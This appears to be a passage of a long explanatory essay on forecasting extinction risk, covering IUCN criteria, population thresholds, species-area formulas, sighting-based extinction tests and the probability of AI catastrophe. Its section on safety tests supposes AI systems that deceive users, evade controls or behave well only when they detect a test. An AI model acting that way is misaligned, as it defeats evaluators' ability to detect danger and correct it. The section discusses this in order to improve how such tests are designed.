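Management is changing too. Two of the three birds with the highest risks are from King Island, and Eco News' *Australian Wildlife Conservancy buys land in Tasmania to protect critically endangered species* (2026) reports that a conservation group has bought 200 hectares there. If the thornbill survives until 2038, its estimated 94% risk of extinction may have been far too high, or the land purchase and other new measures may have saved it. The forecasters write in *Extinct by 2041* (Garnett, Geyle and colleagues, 2022) that they want their paper "proved wrong".

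Broader trends give their pessimism some support. *Trends and patterns in the extinction risk of Australia's birds* reports that 93 birds moved into higher risk categories between 2010 and 2020, and only 20 into lower ones. However, most of that decade came before the forecast, and these figures count changes in risk category, not extinctions.

### What structure cannot supply

A structured procedure can expose a misread question, reduce the influence of dominant people, average out individual errors and leave a record that others can criticise, but it cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares. All the participants in the frog study were conservation biologists, and the researchers acknowledge that this group may overestimate extinction risk. In the 2004 contest, judgement overestimated risk by about 0.20. If the bird experts were too high by the same amount, the expected number of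 extinctions would be about five instead of ten. Nobody knows whether they were, and repeating the exercise with more conservation biologists would not answer that question.

A procedure also cannot create knowledge that no participant has. The contest's entrants could have discussed the small plant at length without learning how badly inbreeding would affect it, unless one of them had suspected the problem or thought to ask the Sensible Biologist.

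Hemming and colleagues say that the best predictor of how well people will answer a question is how well they have answered closely related ones. Without such a record, they recommend test questions with known answers. An organiser could test ecologists on next year's bird counts and give more weight to those who do well. But next year's counts mostly depend on this year's, whereas an extinction within 20 years may depend on a disease that has not yet arrived. None of these studies tested whether people who are good at predicting next year's counts are also good at predicting extinctions within 20 years.

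## Do categories and rules of thumb work when data are missing?

Expert panels are slow. The two Australian panels of 2018 together judged 81 birds and mammals, but conservationists have to set priorities among many thousands of species, most of which have no repeated population counts. For species without such counts, they use cruder tools. They sort species into categories, compare a population's size with a standard minimum, or estimate from habitat loss how many species will disappear.

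### The Red List criteria

The most widely used of these tools is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which sorts species by extinction risk. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors had classified 172,620 species by 2025 and placed 48,646 of them in the three threatened categories: Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered.

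A species belongs in one of these categories if it meets any one of five criteria, which IUCN has not changed since 2001. The table gives the main thresholds.

| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fall in numbers over ten years or three generations | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| B. Size of range, with other signs of danger | under 20,000 km² | under 5,000 km² | under 100 km² |
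| C. Adults in a declining population | under 10,000 | under 2,500 | under 250 |
| D. Adults in any population | under 1,000 | under 250 | under 50 |
| E. Calculated probability of extinction | 10% within 100 years | 20% within 20 years or five generations | 50% within 10 years or three generations |

Where the table gives a choice of periods, the longer one applies, up to 100 years for future periods. Criterion A has higher thresholds if the cause of the decline is known and reversible and has stopped. The "other signs" in criterion B include a continuing decline and a population split into isolated fragments.

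Criteria A to D measure symptoms, so assessors can list a species without knowing what is killing it. They don't always need population counts either. For many forest species, they have inferred declines from satellite maps of deforestation. Criterion B, which needs only information about range and habitat, is the most widely used.

Assessors rarely use criterion E, which requires an estimate of the extinction probability itself, usually from a PVA. IUCN (2024) offers three possible reasons. A reliable analysis needs more data than are available for most species. The thresholds in A to D may also be more cautious, to allow for missing information. Finally, a species can qualify under any one of A to D, which gives it four chances instead of the one that E provides. If each of the four had an independent 20% chance of flagging a species, the chance that at least one would do so would be 59%.

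When the criteria point to different categories, the species goes into the most severe one. Akçakaya and colleagues compare this to an emergency doctor who responds to a patient's worst symptom instead of averaging all the symptoms. Assessors also move a species to a higher-risk category without delay, but they normally move it down only after it has not met the higher category's criteria for five years. These cautious rules make sense for deciding what to protect, but they mean a category is not a neutral estimate of risk.

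Some forecasters nevertheless treat the criterion E thresholds as the extinction risk of every species in a category. One forecast made this way predicted 27 extinctions of Australian birds by 2038, while the expert panel expected 10. Most Endangered species were listed because of a decline or a small range, and nobody has calculated that they have a 20% chance of dying out within 20 years.

### Do the categories predict extinction?

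Akçakaya and colleagues argue that nobody can test the Red List by tracking species after they are listed, because listing a species may prompt people to protect it. But tracking would still clearly show that the categories had failed if species in the lowest-risk category, Least Concern, often died out.

Researchers can avoid the problem by assessing species whose fate is already known. Keith, McCarthy and colleagues (2004), in *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction*, had eight assessors apply several classification systems to 18 pairs of birds and mammals. One species in each pair had died out and the other had survived. The assessors used information from before the extinction, and before any Red List existed. Their assessments differed widely because they interpreted the same evidence differently. When the researchers combined the assessors' views and allowed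 for uncertainty in the inputs, the extinct species ranked as more threatened in 70–80% of pairs and as less threatened in only 10–20%. Subjective judgement did about as well as the classification systems.

Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided result, so the categories have some discrimination. But the test is weak evidence about calibration, because half of the species in it had died out, a far higher share than in any ordinary list. Suppose 10 of 1,000 species will die out in the next 50 years, and a category includes 8 of those 10 along with 20% of the others. It would contain 206 species, of which only about 4% would die out. The category would help people choose which species to watch, but being in it would not make extinction probable.

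Researchers have turned categories into probabilities by counting how often species move from one category to another. If they know what share of Vulnerable birds become Endangered each decade, what share of Endangered birds become Critically Endangered, and so on, they can combine these rates to calculate how long a bird species can be expected to last. This method needs data on very few extinctions. Applied to changes in birds' categories between 1988 and 2016, it gives an expected lifetime of 1,691 years for Vulnerable species and 3,347 years for Least Concern species. If the danger were the same every year, 1,691 years would correspond to a risk of about 6% per century, compared with criterion E's minimum of 10%.

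*Anthropocene Imperilment of Ancient Diversity and Evolutionary Potential in Terrestrial Vertebrates* (Pyron, Moura and colleagues, 2025) used these lifetimes to check a model that estimates the probability that each of 33,281 land vertebrate species will go extinct within 500 years. The model predicts risk from features such as range size, body size and known threats. For Vulnerable birds, it implied a lifetime of 1,693 years, almost exactly the figure from the category changes. For birds of Least Concern, it implied 8,953 years, compared with 3,347 from the category changes. If the yearly risk is constant, about 54 of 1,000 Least Concern species would go extinct within 500 years by the model's figure, and about 139 by the figure from the category changes.

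The 1,691 years is an extrapolation from 28 years of category changes, although Pyron and colleagues describe it as "observed". They also call the close match an independent validation, but they trained their model on Red List categories, so the two methods are not fully independent. If assessors systematically overestimate the danger to certain kinds of birds, both figures could be wrong in the same direction. The match shows that the model reproduces what the Red List implies about Vulnerable birds, but it doesn't show that the birds will die out at that rate.

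### An endangered eel with almost no calculated risk

The criteria can give very different results for the same species, as they do for the Japanese eel. IUCN has classified it as Endangered since 2014 under criterion A, because its numbers have fallen steeply. Hakoyama applied criterion E to two records of Japanese catches from 1957 to 2020, one of glass eels (the young that arrive at the coast) and one of older eels from inland waters.

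| Category and horizon | Threshold | Risk from glass eels | Risk from older eels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered, 25.5 years | 50% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Endangered, 42.5 years | 20% | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁶ | 9 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Vulnerable, 100 years | 10% | 3 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Even the highest upper limit among the 95% intervals, which Hakoyama calculated with the w-z method, is only 0.4%.

The two results are compatible because criterion A measures a proportional fall, whereas criterion E also depends on how many animals are left. The catch of older eels shrank by about 6% a year, or 78% over three generations, which is well past the threshold for Endangered. But Hakoyama's calculation starts with roughly 300,000 eels. At that rate of decline, about 24,000 would be left after 42.5 years, and the population would not fall to a single eel for more than two centuries.

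Hakoyama concludes that criterion A systematically overestimates extinction risk in large populations, and that money could go to species that aren't threatened. Under the random-walk model, it overestimates the risk even in small populations. Suppose a population has the eel's generation length and variance and halves every three generations, which is enough for Endangered under criterion A. The extinction formula gives it a 20% risk over five generations only if it starts with about eight animals. Few biologists would consider a population of 20 safe if it kept halving, but the formula makes it look safe because it omits the dangers specific to small populations.

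The same omission affects the eel's forecast for the next century. Japanese eels form a single breeding population that spawns at sea, and a few scattered adults might never find each other. If the threshold is 1,000 older eels instead of one, the same formula gives a probability of about 60% that the population will fall to that level within 100 years.

Catch records are another source of doubt, because catches can fall more slowly than the number of eels if fishers work harder or use better gear as eels become scarce. Hakoyama tested several assumptions about fishing effort and reached the same conclusion each time. Hakoyama also treated the local catch as the whole population, which makes the eel look rarer than it is. For the result for the Endangered category to change, the older eels would have to be declining by about 24% a year, not 6%.

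The assumption that the process will stay constant matters more. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a new disease or a change in ocean currents would stop the eels from breeding is vastly greater than 5 × 10⁻⁷⁶. (The Japan Fisheries Agency, which oversees eel fishing, funded the research, and Hakoyama declares no conflict of interest.)

The passenger pigeon shows why a steep decline deserves attention even when many animals remain. It was perhaps the most abundant land bird in North America, with 3 to 5 billion individuals in the 1800s, yet it had disappeared from the wild by the end of that century. A random walk fitted to years of little change before the slaughter would have given it almost no chance of dying out. Akçakaya and colleagues cite a study which found that the Red List criteria would have classed it as threatened long before it disappeared. One species can't show how often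 criterion A, which measures decline, raises false alarms.

### Are 5,000 adults enough?

In 2010, Lochran Traill and colleagues revived the minimum viable population as a single number for all species. They argued that conservationists in developing countries lack the resources to analyse each species and therefore need a rule of thumb. Their rule was that a population needs at least 5,000 adults, a figure that a popular summary called "a magic number". They also suggested considering how far a population falls below that number when deciding where to spend money.

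The rule rested mainly on three earlier studies, which Flather and colleagues reanalysed. All three estimated the population needed for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations.

| Material | Typical minimum population |
|---|---|
| Vortex simulations of 102 vertebrates | 7,316 (mean) |
| Series of counts for 1,198 populations | 1,181 (median) |
| 287 published estimates for 212 species | 4,169 (median) |

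Short studies make populations look too safe, so the original researchers adjusted each vertebrate estimate to approximate what 40 generations of data would have given. But half of the populations had less than two generations of data, and only two had more than 15, so the adjustment was mostly extrapolation. Flather and colleagues calculated the uncertainty from this adjustment alone. For 61 of the 102 species, the resulting interval did not include 5,000, lying entirely above it for 40 species and entirely below it for 21.

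The median from the count data depended heavily on which populations the researchers included. Almost half were declining, and a declining population may need an implausibly large starting size to last 40 generations. The calculated minimum was more than about half a billion individuals for 442 populations, and more than a billion for the rook. When Flather and colleagues kept only populations with fairly stable numbers, the median fell from 1,181 to 355.

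Published estimates varied widely even for a single species. After the researchers adjusted them to the same standard, nine estimates for the grizzly bear still ranged from 395 to 44,259. Shaffer's much lower figure was for an easier standard. Among the 52 species with more than one estimate, the highest was typically about 15 times the lowest.

Supporters of the rule had been encouraged that estimates did not differ clearly between groups such as mammals and birds. Flather and colleagues reply that the estimates vary so much within each group that a real difference between groups would be hard to detect. Failing to find one is therefore not evidence that a single number suits every species.

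A population's size also matters less than its trend. A population of 5,000 that shrinks by 10% a year will fall to 50 in about 44 years. The brush-tailed rock wallaby numbers in the tens of thousands but is declining steadily because of introduced predators and competitors, whereas the Puerto Rican parrot had fewer than 100 mature birds and was increasing. The Red List accounts for trends better than the 5,000 rule does, because under criteria C and D a population of 5,000 adults counts as Vulnerable if it is declining but not if it is stable.

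Flather and colleagues agree that long-term survival probably requires several populations with thousands of individuals in total, rather than hundreds, so 5,000 is reasonable as a rough order of magnitude. But it is a poor basis for dividing up money, because it doesn't indicate why a population is declining or whether anyone can stop the decline.

### From lost habitat to lost species

Ecologists can also forecast how many species a region will lose without identifying any of them. Larger areas contain more species, but doubling an area does not double the number. The usual formula for this species-area relationship is:

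S = cA^z

- S is the number of species.
- A is the area of habitat.
- c is a constant that depends on the region and the kind of organism.
- z measures how quickly the number of species rises with area. It is often about 0.25 for islands, and has nothing to do with the z in the w-z method.

If habitat shrinks from A to a smaller area a, the formula predicts that a share 1 − (a/A)^z of the species will disappear. The constant c cancels out, so a forecaster needs only the remaining share of habitat and a value for z.

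| Habitat destroyed | Species lost, z = 0.15 | Species lost, z = 0.25 | Species lost, z = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 50% | 68% | 80% |

In 1995, Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins tested the formula on the birds of eastern North America, where settlers had cleared about half of the forest. Only 28 of the roughly 160 forest species lived nowhere else. With z at 0.25, the formula predicts that 4.5 of those 28 would go extinct, and four had. If applied to all 160, it would have predicted 25 extinctions, because that total includes birds that could survive in other forests.

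The formula predicted about the right total, but this makes it look better than it is. One of the four birds was the passenger pigeon, which people had hunted on a huge scale, and the formula doesn't describe everything that killed the birds.

Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in 2011 that the method always overestimates extinctions. Ecologists often measure the relationship by surveying larger and larger areas and counting the species they find. They count a species as soon as they find one individual, but it dies out only when its last individual is gone. If a tree species grows in ten of a forest's 100 squares, scattered at random, a survey of ten squares has a 67% chance of finding it, while clearing ten squares has almost no chance of destroying it. He and Hubbell found that using the survey curve in reverse to estimate extinctions could overestimate them by more than 160%.

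Henrique Pereira and colleagues objected to the word "always" in 2012, arguing that the error depends on the shapes of the survey plots and the destroyed habitat. If the remaining habitat has the same shape as the survey plots, the curve correctly gives the number of species still living there.

Another reply was that some extinctions are delayed. The alternative that He and Hubbell proposed counts only species that lose their entire habitat at once, but others survive the clearing in populations too small to last. Joel Rybicki and Ilkka Hanski simulated both immediate and later losses in 2013 and concluded that the alternative underestimates extinctions. A z of about 0.1 approximated short-term losses well, and 0.25 predicted long-term losses. If half the habitat is destroyed, those values imply that 7% of species disappear soon and 16% eventually. When less than about a fifth of the habitat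 remained, in scattered fragments, even the usual formulas predicted too few extinctions. The formula can therefore greatly exaggerate immediate losses, as He and Hubbell argued, but their result doesn't show that the remaining species are safe.

### When will the committed species die out?

The species-area formula doesn't predict when extinctions will happen. Ecologists call a species "committed to extinction" if its remaining habitat is too small to support it indefinitely, even though it may survive for decades or centuries.

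Chris Thomas and colleagues used the term in a famous 2004 paper on climate change. They modelled where 1,103 species would find a suitable climate in 2050 and applied the species-area relationship to the changes in their ranges. Under a mid-range warming scenario, they estimated that 15–37% of the species would be committed to extinction. The 2050 date referred to the projected climate, and they did not predict when the species would disappear.

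Newspapers reported that more than a million species would be extinct by 2050. Deriving that claim from the paper required extending the percentages from the sample to all land species and treating the date by which species would be committed to extinction as the date they would be extinct. Richard Ladle and colleagues complained in *Nature* that year that the press had misrepresented the research, and warned that such claims could damage conservationists' credibility.

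The date matters a great deal. Suppose 240 of 1,000 species are, in 2050, committed to extinction. If half of the remaining committed species die out every 50 years, 120 will be gone by 2100. If half die out every 500 years, only about 16 will be gone by then. Both outcomes are consistent with 24% of species being committed to extinction, so counting extinctions in 2050 could not show whether that figure was right. People could also restore habitat in the meantime and save some of these species.

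Even recent forecasts don't all give dates for extinctions. In 2024, Mark Urban combined 485 studies of climate change and estimated that about 5% of species would be at risk of extinction if the world warmed by 2.7°C, and about a third under the highest emissions. These estimates depend on temperature and give no dates.

If present threats continue, Pyron and colleagues expect about 5,000 species of land vertebrates, or 15%, to die out within 500 years. They predict about 950 to 980 extinctions among birds, while earlier projections for the next few hundred years ranged from 226 to 1,305. Their total for land vertebrates averages about ten extinctions a year, which observers could start to check within decades. In a 2025 study, Kristen Saban and John Wiens counted 912 documented extinctions of plants and animals over the past 500 years, or fewer than two a year. They found that the rate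 had fallen over the past century in several groups, including land vertebrates. Some of that fall may reflect how long biologists take to declare a species extinct, but the forecast still requires a much faster rate than the historical record shows.

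## What can be inferred when nothing has been observed?

Biologists are slow to declare a species extinct partly because they almost never see its last member die. Usually they have only the dates of past sightings, followed by a period with none. Some used to treat a species as extinct if nobody had seen it for 50 years. But *Missing and presumed lost* (Smith and Solow, 2011) points out that what a gap in sightings implies depends on how often people would see the species if it were alive. For example, nobody had recorded a living coelacanth, a large deep-sea fish, until one turned up in 1938.

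### How long a silence is long enough?

In 1993 the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a test that needs only three numbers. McCrea, Cheale and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, give the formula in their review of such methods:

p = (t / T)^n

- T is the number of years during which people could have seen the species.
- t is the year of the last sighting, counted from the start of that period.
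- n is the number of sightings.

Suppose people have looked for an orchid species for 60 years and have seen it ten times, most recently in year 40. If the species survives and people were equally likely to see it at any time, each sighting had a 40/60 chance of falling in the first 40 years. The chance that all ten did so is (40/60)^10, or about 0.017. With only three sightings it would be 0.30, so the same 20 years without a sighting would be only weak evidence of extinction.

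The 1.7% is the chance of going this long without a sighting if the orchid survives. It doesn't mean that the orchid has a 98.3% chance of being extinct, because that chance also depends on how likely the orchid was to survive in the first place. In *A simple Bayesian method of inferring extinction* (2014), Alroy writes that any reasonable person would want to know the chance of extinction, which the older tests do not provide.

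An ecologist can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the orchid survives, but only after stating a prior, meaning a probability judged before looking at the sightings. The Bayesian version of the test in Solow's 1993 paper multiplies the prior odds of survival by (n − 1) / ((T/t)^(n−1) − 1), which is 0.24 for the orchid. This assumes that, if the orchid is extinct, it was equally likely to have died out at any time in the 60 years.

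| Chance of survival before looking at the sightings | Chance of survival afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 99% | 96% |

The test result is 1.7% in every row. The sightings are only about four times as likely if the orchid died out as if it survived. They are not very likely even if it died out, because an orchid that died out at a random time would probably have done so before year 40, when someone saw it alive.

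Alroy set his prior partly from the sightings, by assuming that a species had a 50% chance of going extinct over a period as long as the span of its sightings. Solow objected that this had no clear justification, and showed how much the choice of prior matters for the dodo, which sailors reported in nine different years from 1598 to 1662. Alroy's prior gives a 19% chance that the bird was extinct by 1672. Solow's preferred prior, which treats every possible yearly chance of extinction as equally likely, gives 28%, and one that spreads the extinction date evenly over about four centuries gives 6%. Solow accepted that nobody could call one of these answers right and another wrong.

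### When a silence misleads

All these calculations assume that people would have kept seeing a surviving species as often as before, which fails if the species is dwindling. Smith and Solow applied the test to the Caribbean monk seal, which has five modern sightings, from 1915 to 1952. If the seals had survived and the sighting rate had stayed constant, the chance of such a long gap without sightings was 2.2%. If they had survived but sightings had become rarer as their numbers fell, the chance was 17%. There is no sign of such a decline in the record, but five sightings could hardly reveal one. McCrea and colleagues warn that nobody can check a method's assumptions from sightings alone.

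A fall in search effort has the same effect. If botanists searched for the orchid only a fifth as much after year 40, the 20 years without a sighting count as four, and the chance of such a gap rises from 1.7% to (40/44)^10, or 39%.

This kind of mistake helped to make a living snail look extinct. In 2007 the biologist Justin Gerlach reported in the journal *Biology Letters* that the Aldabra banded snail, from an atoll in the Indian Ocean, had died out because of climate change. Hambler, Coe and colleagues (2007), in *“Extinction” of Rhachistia aldabrae contested*, replied that an expedition had put some 50 person-years of research into the atoll between 1967 and 1977, and that activity had fallen steeply since. Nobody had ever visited most of the snail's habitat. Gerlach had also missed sightings that Hambler made in 1981, 1983 and 1988. With these included, Solow's test gave 0.20, well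 above the usual cut-off of 0.05, even without any allowance for the reduced effort. (The reply labels this figure a "probability of survival", which is the misreading described above.)

Hambler and colleagues predicted that someone would find the Aldabran banded snail again. The journal rejected their comment after peer review, according to Retraction Watch's *At a snail's pace* (2014). IUCN declared the snail extinct in 2009, but in August 2014 an expedition found it in dense scrub in a little-visited part of Aldabra atoll, according to Carbon Brief's *Climate change and the extinction of the Aldabran banded snail*.

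Doubtful sightings can mislead in the other direction, by making an extinct species look alive. Hunters supposedly shot Algeria's last Barbary lion in 1893. In *Examining the Extinction of the Barbary Lion* (2013), Black, Fellous and colleagues collected later reports, the last from bus passengers who said they saw a lion in 1956. They treated every report as genuine and estimated that Algeria's lions died out in about 1958. If they were right, lions survived for more than 60 years after 1893, though people reported them less than once every six or seven years.

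How far to trust such reports is a matter of judgement. For *Assessing uncertainty in sighting records* (2015), Lee, Black and colleagues asked five experts to rate 32 of them. When asked directly whether a sighting was of a Barbary lion, the experts typically gave a probability of 79%. They also scored how easily someone could confuse the animal with another, how competent the observer was, and whether anyone could verify the report. These scores typically averaged about 67%. The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, since a sighting can be genuine even if nobody can verify it.

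Lee, Bowman and Roberts (2017), in *Are extinction opinions extinct?*, then found that replacing the experts' scores with random numbers hardly changed the estimated extinction date. The prior probability of extinction mattered more. With reports up to 1953, a 90% prior gave an extinction date of 1936 for the lions, a 50% prior gave 1931, and a 10% prior gave 1924, a year before a photographer captured a wild lion on film from an aeroplane. With the full record to 2016, which added the bus passengers' 1956 report and 60 years without further reports, all three priors gave 1954. The additional data removed the disagreement about the prior, but the date now depended heavily on the 1956 report.

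Mistaken declarations of extinction are less common than lists of rediscovered species suggest. *The World's Rediscovered Species* (Scheffers, Yong and colleagues, 2011) reports that scientists rediscovered 351 species over 122 years, but that researchers had considered only 106 of them extinct. Most of the 351 were so rare or hard to find that their original description was the only confirmed record.

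### What humanity's survival shows

Human extinction has never been observed, but the length of time humans have survived is evidence about how likely it is. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that evidence to estimate how high the risk from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases could be. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, their chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been 10%.

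Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural rate of human extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these limits are about 0.7% and 0.1%. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. As with the orchid, the one in a million is the chance of seeing such a record if the rate were at the limit, not the chance that the rate is that high. But this record is so long that only an extreme prior would make much difference. The limits also fit other evidence, including how long other human species lasted and how rarely mass extinctions occur.

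The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years and advanced AI for far fewer, so our ancestors' survival provides no evidence about whether people can survive either. Their survival can still help us assess natural dangers that technology has made worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease at more than 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the risk by at least 14.

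### Four years without an AI catastrophe

No AI catastrophe occurred in the four years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2026, whether catastrophe means extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity. If the yearly probability of catastrophe, p, is constant, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)^4. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 53%, so 53% is the 95% upper limit on p. The table gives the limit for longer records.

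| Years without a catastrophe | 95% upper limit on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For long records with no events, the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk is roughly three divided by the number of years. Four years without a catastrophe can refute the view that one is more likely than not each year, but they barely help to decide between the views that people actually dispute. The chance of four such years is 96% if the yearly risk is 1% and 66% if it is 10%. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely in 2022 should now give the lower one a probability of 59%.

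Even the 53% limit depends on assuming a constant risk, which is hard to defend when the systems change so much from year to year. If only the past year's systems were capable of causing a catastrophe, the relevant record is one year long and the limit rises to 95%. If no existing system is capable of it, the quiet years are like the years in which nobody searched the snail's scrub, and they set no limit on the danger from future systems.

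Human extinction poses a further difficulty because nobody would be left to record it. Ecologists can record the extinction of the orchid, but people who ask whether humanity has survived will always find that it has. A long record of survival might therefore mean that the risk was low, or it might mean that we were lucky, as anyone able to ask must have been if the risk was high. This problem, called an observation selection effect, is much weaker for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because most people would be alive to record it.

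Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far survivorship bias could distort their upper limits on the natural extinction rate. They assumed that early humans needed some further development, such as language or science, before they could study their own history. If that development could happen at any time, the strictest limit rose by a factor of only about 1.2, however unlikely the development was. This is because when extinction usually comes quickly, the few populations that produce scientists must produce them quickly too. If humans typically died out after 1,000 years, any scientists who did appear would usually look back on about 1,000 years of history, not 200,000.

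The argument fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to appear, because every scientist would then see a long history, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed schedule is implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

People able to study AI risk already existed when the four years began, so by the same reasoning those years count as ordinary evidence. Someone in 2022 who believed the yearly risk of extinction was 53% should have been 95% confident that they would not live to the end of 2026. Someone who instead takes it as given that they are alive today learns nothing about extinction risk from the four years. The choice between these views makes little practical difference, because four years of survival is weak evidence.

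### What a clean safety test is worth

Developers can look for danger before any catastrophe by testing an AI system for behaviour such as deceiving its users or evading its controls. Finding none is strong evidence that the behaviour is absent only if the test has high power, meaning a high chance of exposing the behaviour in a system that has it.

Ecologists sometimes state the chance that a survey will detect a species that is present. *Identifying species threatened with local extinction in tropical reef fisheries* puts this chance at 60–80% for underwater surveys of fish and only 40–60% for naturalists' species lists. An underwater survey therefore has a 20–40% chance of missing a fish species that is present.

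Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system has some dangerous behaviour. The table shows the probability they should assign to it after a test that finds nothing.

| Power of the test | Remaining chance that the behaviour is present |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions can fail for different reasons. If ten independent tests each have a 50% chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if the behaviour appears only when a system has access to real money, ten tests without real money will all miss it. More tests also wouldn't help if the system can distinguish a test from real use and behaves well only in the test.

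A large number of trials can also give false comfort. If 1,000 test conversations contain no dangerous behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 0.3%. At that rate, a billion real conversations would include about three million cases. The limit is also valid only if the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which they rarely are when testers write them.

A safety report should therefore state how likely its tests were to find the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised a developer's risk report on this point in October 2026. Testers can estimate this probability by training a system to misbehave in a known way and counting how often colleagues who have not been told about the flaw discover it. A botanist could do the same by planting orchids for a survey team to find. The estimate will be too high if the planted orchids are in places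 where they are easier to find than the wild ones. AI testers cannot easily check whether their planted flaws are also too easy to find, because they do not know where an unplanted flaw would be.

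## How are AI catastrophe probabilities made, and how have they fared?

People who publish a probability of AI catastrophe rely on judgement, because four years without incident and a safety test that found no problems are not enough to produce one. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources on the chances of human extinction and similar disasters. Researchers who study asteroids or volcanoes could start from records of past events, but every source that discussed AI relied at least partly on someone's opinion.

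### Single opinions

People in the field call their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe "p(doom)", and each figure that reaches the news is usually one well-known person's estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar figures, including 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, and up to 20% from Elon Musk.

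Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the same figure as a 25% chance of human extinction, but things could go very badly without humans going extinct. This mistake matters because a probability can depend heavily on the threshold used. For the deer herd, moving the threshold from 50 animals to one changed the estimate from 45% to 0.1%.

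Estimates with clearer definitions still differ enormously. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, lists estimates for the period up to 2120 that range from 0.0005%, by the researcher James Fodor, to 10%, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, while Fodor counts only extinction, but that can hardly explain a 20,000-fold difference. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave estimates in between, with 1.9% for extinction by 2100 and 4% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

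Beard and colleagues complain that people who offer such figures seldom say how uncertain they are. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty fairly well, but few of the estimators mentioned having had any. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number for something so complicated.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and varied the wording of the cause between respondents.

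| Cause in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% |

A disaster caused by losing control of AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%.

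Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. A journalist could truthfully report either that the typical researcher put the risk at 5% or that about half put it at 10% or more.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Their answers cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% may consider that far too high to accept, while one who puts it at 20% may oppose a pause because less careful developers would ignore it.

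A median also doesn't show how far people disagree. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal shows answers from another survey, in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

The format of the question can matter even more than its wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

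titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. The lightning example may have pulled answers down. But percentages may equally have pulled them up, because people rarely use a percentage below 1 in everyday life. Whatever the true risk is, at least one of the two medians is wrong by a factor of more than 700. These respondents were members of the public, and specialists who have thought about the question for years may be steadier.

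### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on AI and other dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly short-term ones in politics and economics. As in the IDEA procedure, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them. They also wrote down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones.

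The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They defined extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, which an ecologist would call quasi-extinction. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
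| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
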